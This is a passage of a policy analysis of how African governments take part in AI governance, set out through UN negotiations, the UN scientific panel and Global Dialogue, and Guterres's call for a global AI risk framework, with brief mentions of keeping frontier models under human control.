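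UN procedure also favours groups. At an Assembly briefing on AI in June 2026, speakers for groups went first and had five minutes each, while countries speaking only for themselves had three, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A small mission can rely on its group's speaker instead of writing its own statement. African governments already have diplomats in New York but have to send a new delegation to every summit.

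The United Nations also has disadvantages. Agreement among 193 governments takes longer than agreement among 28, and the General Assembly cannot give orders to AI companies. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, objecting that the panel and the related dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. But most leading AI companies are American, and outvoting the US government does not give anyone access to their models.

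### Who was missing from seven AI initiatives

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contains the best-known figures on exclusion. Seven countries had taken part in all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, and 118 had taken part in none.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
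|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

Only six African states took part in any of the seven initiatives. These were the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the G20's AI principles, the OECD's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, and declarations by G7 ministers and the Global Partnership on AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda must be among the six because they endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts. South Africa is presumably a fourth because it belongs to the G20.

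The count is weak evidence of what African governments wanted, because several of these initiatives were open only to members of particular groups. The seven countries with a full score are the G7, and no other country could have matched them. The advisory body also deliberately left out UN texts, so a country could be among the 118 and still have supported both of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI. The figures are also out of date. Including the declarations from Paris and New Delhi would reduce the African total from 48 to at most 39.

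### Kenya, Zambia and the UN negotiations

In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The President of the UN General Assembly (2023) had appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, to co-facilitate the negotiations. The Standard mistakenly reported that Kenya had co-facilitated them with Sweden. Namibia and Germany co-facilitated the negotiations on the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement that includes the Compact, according to the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session*.

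Kenya influenced the Compact less directly. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was one of six Africans on the 39-member advisory body, and Opoku noted that the body's report informed the text. Kenya had also co-sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024.

Its larger role came afterwards, when governments negotiated how the panel and the dialogue would work. Costa Rica and Spain ran the talks. Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission was the G77's lead negotiator, according to *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025). When the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, the Group of 77 and China (2025) thanked Kenya for representing it through eight months of negotiation. The group had pressed for strong provisions on capacity-building, a meaningful part in nominating experts, and a clear outcome for the dialogue.

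Oweke was also concerned about who would influence the panel's scientists. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the Assembly that his central question was whether science could stay independent of politics and of the AI industry. She said developing countries knew what it meant to depend on systems they "did not build, cannot inspect, and do not control".

In these talks Kenya had a mandate to speak for other states, which it lacks in the network of safety institutes, and those states could compare the result with their common position. But that position belonged to the whole G77, which also includes dozens of Asian and Latin American countries, and Kenya's success did not produce a common African position.

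### Eight Africans on the scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Eight come from African states: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Africans make up a larger share of this panel than of the bodies that grew out of the summits.

| Body | African share |
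|---|---|
| The network of safety institutes | 1 of 10 members (10%) |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | 3 of 30 nominating countries (10%) |
| UN advisory body, 2023 | 6 of 39 experts (15%) |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 8 of 40 experts (20%) |
| UN General Assembly | 54 of 193 states (28%) |

The comparison is rough, because some rows count governments and others count people. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that several of the eight work abroad. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Vukosi Marivate and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende work at African universities, Pretoria and Makerere respectively. The panel gives Africa more expertise in the discussions but no additional votes, because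 none of the eight represents a government.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because it would leave only 52 that had. Ninety states had endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months earlier, and even if every country absent from Geneva was among them, about 60 of the 90 attended. Guterres may have been using a narrower measure, like the one in the 2024 report.

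Just before the meeting, *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), by the South African policy institute Research ICT Africa, urged African delegations to arrive with a coordinated position based on the AU's Continental AI Strategy. Otherwise, it warned, African states would "continue to negotiate individually with dominant regulatory blocs". It also pointed out that having many overlapping bodies lets governments and companies "forum shop" for the one that suits them. Rich countries can do this more easily because they can afford to attend them all.

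It is unclear whether the African Group at the UN or the AU made its own statement in Geneva, but most African states were represented there through the G77, for which Uruguay spoke. The ten African members of the League of Arab States were also represented at the June briefing in New York, where Saudi Arabia spoke for the league, according to the UAE Mission to the UN. The AU may be having trouble at the UN as well as at the summits, since *Priorities for Africa* (2026), a brief from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, recommended that the AU take part in UN discussions on lethal autonomous weapons.

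In a statement mostly about development, the Group of 77 and China (2026) called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI, and asked for permanent support for capacity-building and new ways to finance it. The group endorsed human oversight and safe, secure systems, but said that countries needed concrete help to put such principles into practice. In Kigali, 52 African states had agreed on much the same priorities.

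### How far the UN bodies deal with frontier risk

The scientific panel deals directly with frontier risk. Its preliminary report found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with Ressa, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two reports are likely to share much of their evidence. But the panel's remit also covers other subjects, from agriculture to child safety, and the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies.

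Frontier risk was less prominent in the Dialogue. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", but the co-chairs found agreement emerging instead on the benefits of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The summary in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not mention weapons or loss of control among these areas of agreement.

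Governments themselves were partly responsible for this. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Tanner and colleagues did not break the governments down by region, but the G77's statement suggests that most African ones favoured capacity-building.

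### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country apply the safeguards (allAfrica, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the panel and the Dialogue should help governments agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This would bring frontier risk into the UN, the forum where African states have the most votes.

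Participants in Bridgetown combined the two agendas, much as Finland's president and other leaders had in their September call. They wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and regional pools of advanced chips to give every country some computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested that small states might have leverage as customers. She said the right to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale".

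No African government or AU body appears to have responded publicly by early December. Less than two weeks had passed, so their silence is weak evidence of their positions, and Presidents Ruto and Ramaphosa had already supported something similar by signing the September call.

The timetable is unpromising, though. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, six months before Guterres's deadline. Meanwhile, the invitation-based texts are still gaining support. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, twice the number of countries on the Dutch government's list two weeks earlier. He did not name the new signatories, so African countries other than Sierra Leone may have signed.

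### Whether African governments have chosen the UN instead

The case for seeing their low engagement at the summits as a choice of forum rests on four premises:

1. States with few AI companies have more influence at the UN than at meetings where the host chooses the guests.
2. African governments have too few officials to take a full part in both.
3. African governments have been active on AI at the UN.
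4. The UN's work covers enough of the summits' subject to count as engagement with it.

If all four hold, African governments have not neglected frontier AI. They have taken the matter to a place where they count for more.

The first premise holds for the wording of UN texts. Kenya and the G77 helped to shape a resolution that every member state accepted, and African governments did nothing comparable at the summits. The second premise is plausible for contributing to negotiations but not for signing, which takes so little work that even states as small as Gambia and Seychelles did it in New Delhi.

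The third premise is true of a few governments. Kenya, Zambia and Namibia had demanding roles in the negotiations. Many others may have done little more at the UN than send a delegation to Geneva and belong to the G77. They would have had UN seats anyway, so they have not necessarily chosen to use them for AI.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The panel studies frontier risk, but the Dialogue, where governments speak, has so far produced little agreement on it. An African minister who went to Geneva instead of New Delhi would have found the same emphasis on access and skills. The premise will become much stronger if governments take up Guterres's framework.

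The argument that African governments chose between the summits and the UN fits 2026 better than November 2023, when most of them probably had no invitation to Bletchley Park and the UN had only just appointed its advisory body. In 2026 a government could endorse the New Delhi declaration in February and attend the UN Dialogue in July.

African states do not generally seem to treat the UN as a substitute for the summits. Kenya is active in both, although Zambia and Namibia are active at the UN and have signed no summit document. Of the eight African countries with experts on the UN scientific panel, five have signed at least one summit document, compared with ten of the other 46. This suggests that countries with more people working on AI take part in both, but it is thin evidence about their governments because the experts serve as individuals.

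### What the UN cannot do

Even a government that has sincerely chosen the UN misses out on experience in testing models, because neither of the new UN bodies tests them. The panel reviews existing research, and the Dialogue has no power to make binding decisions. A government that wants its officials to learn how to evaluate an AI agent would gain more from one of the network's joint exercises than from two days of speeches.

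Testing practices are also forming before the UN can influence them. The network published its first guidance on evaluation the same month the Dialogue first met. The American member of the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If diplomats start drafting common approaches to testing in 2027, they will probably begin with methods that these institutes and companies already use.

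This objection also applies to the summits. Those testing agreements are between the American government and individual companies, and signing a summit declaration or joining the network does not make a country a party to them. Attending more summits would have brought most African governments little closer to getting access to an unreleased model. At the UN, they can at least demand that access, or the results of other countries' tests, as part of a wider bargain over the framework.

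The same few African states might lead at both the summits and the UN, in which case changing the forum would not broaden participation much. This is largely true of Kenya, which belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, negotiated for the G77 at the UN and was among the partner countries France invited to the G7 summit in June 2026. Rwanda and Nigeria are on the AI for Good Global Commission.

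The objection is weaker for other roles at the UN. Zambia and Namibia led negotiations though neither had signed at a summit. The scientific panel has members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, which have not signed either, but none from Kenya or Rwanda.
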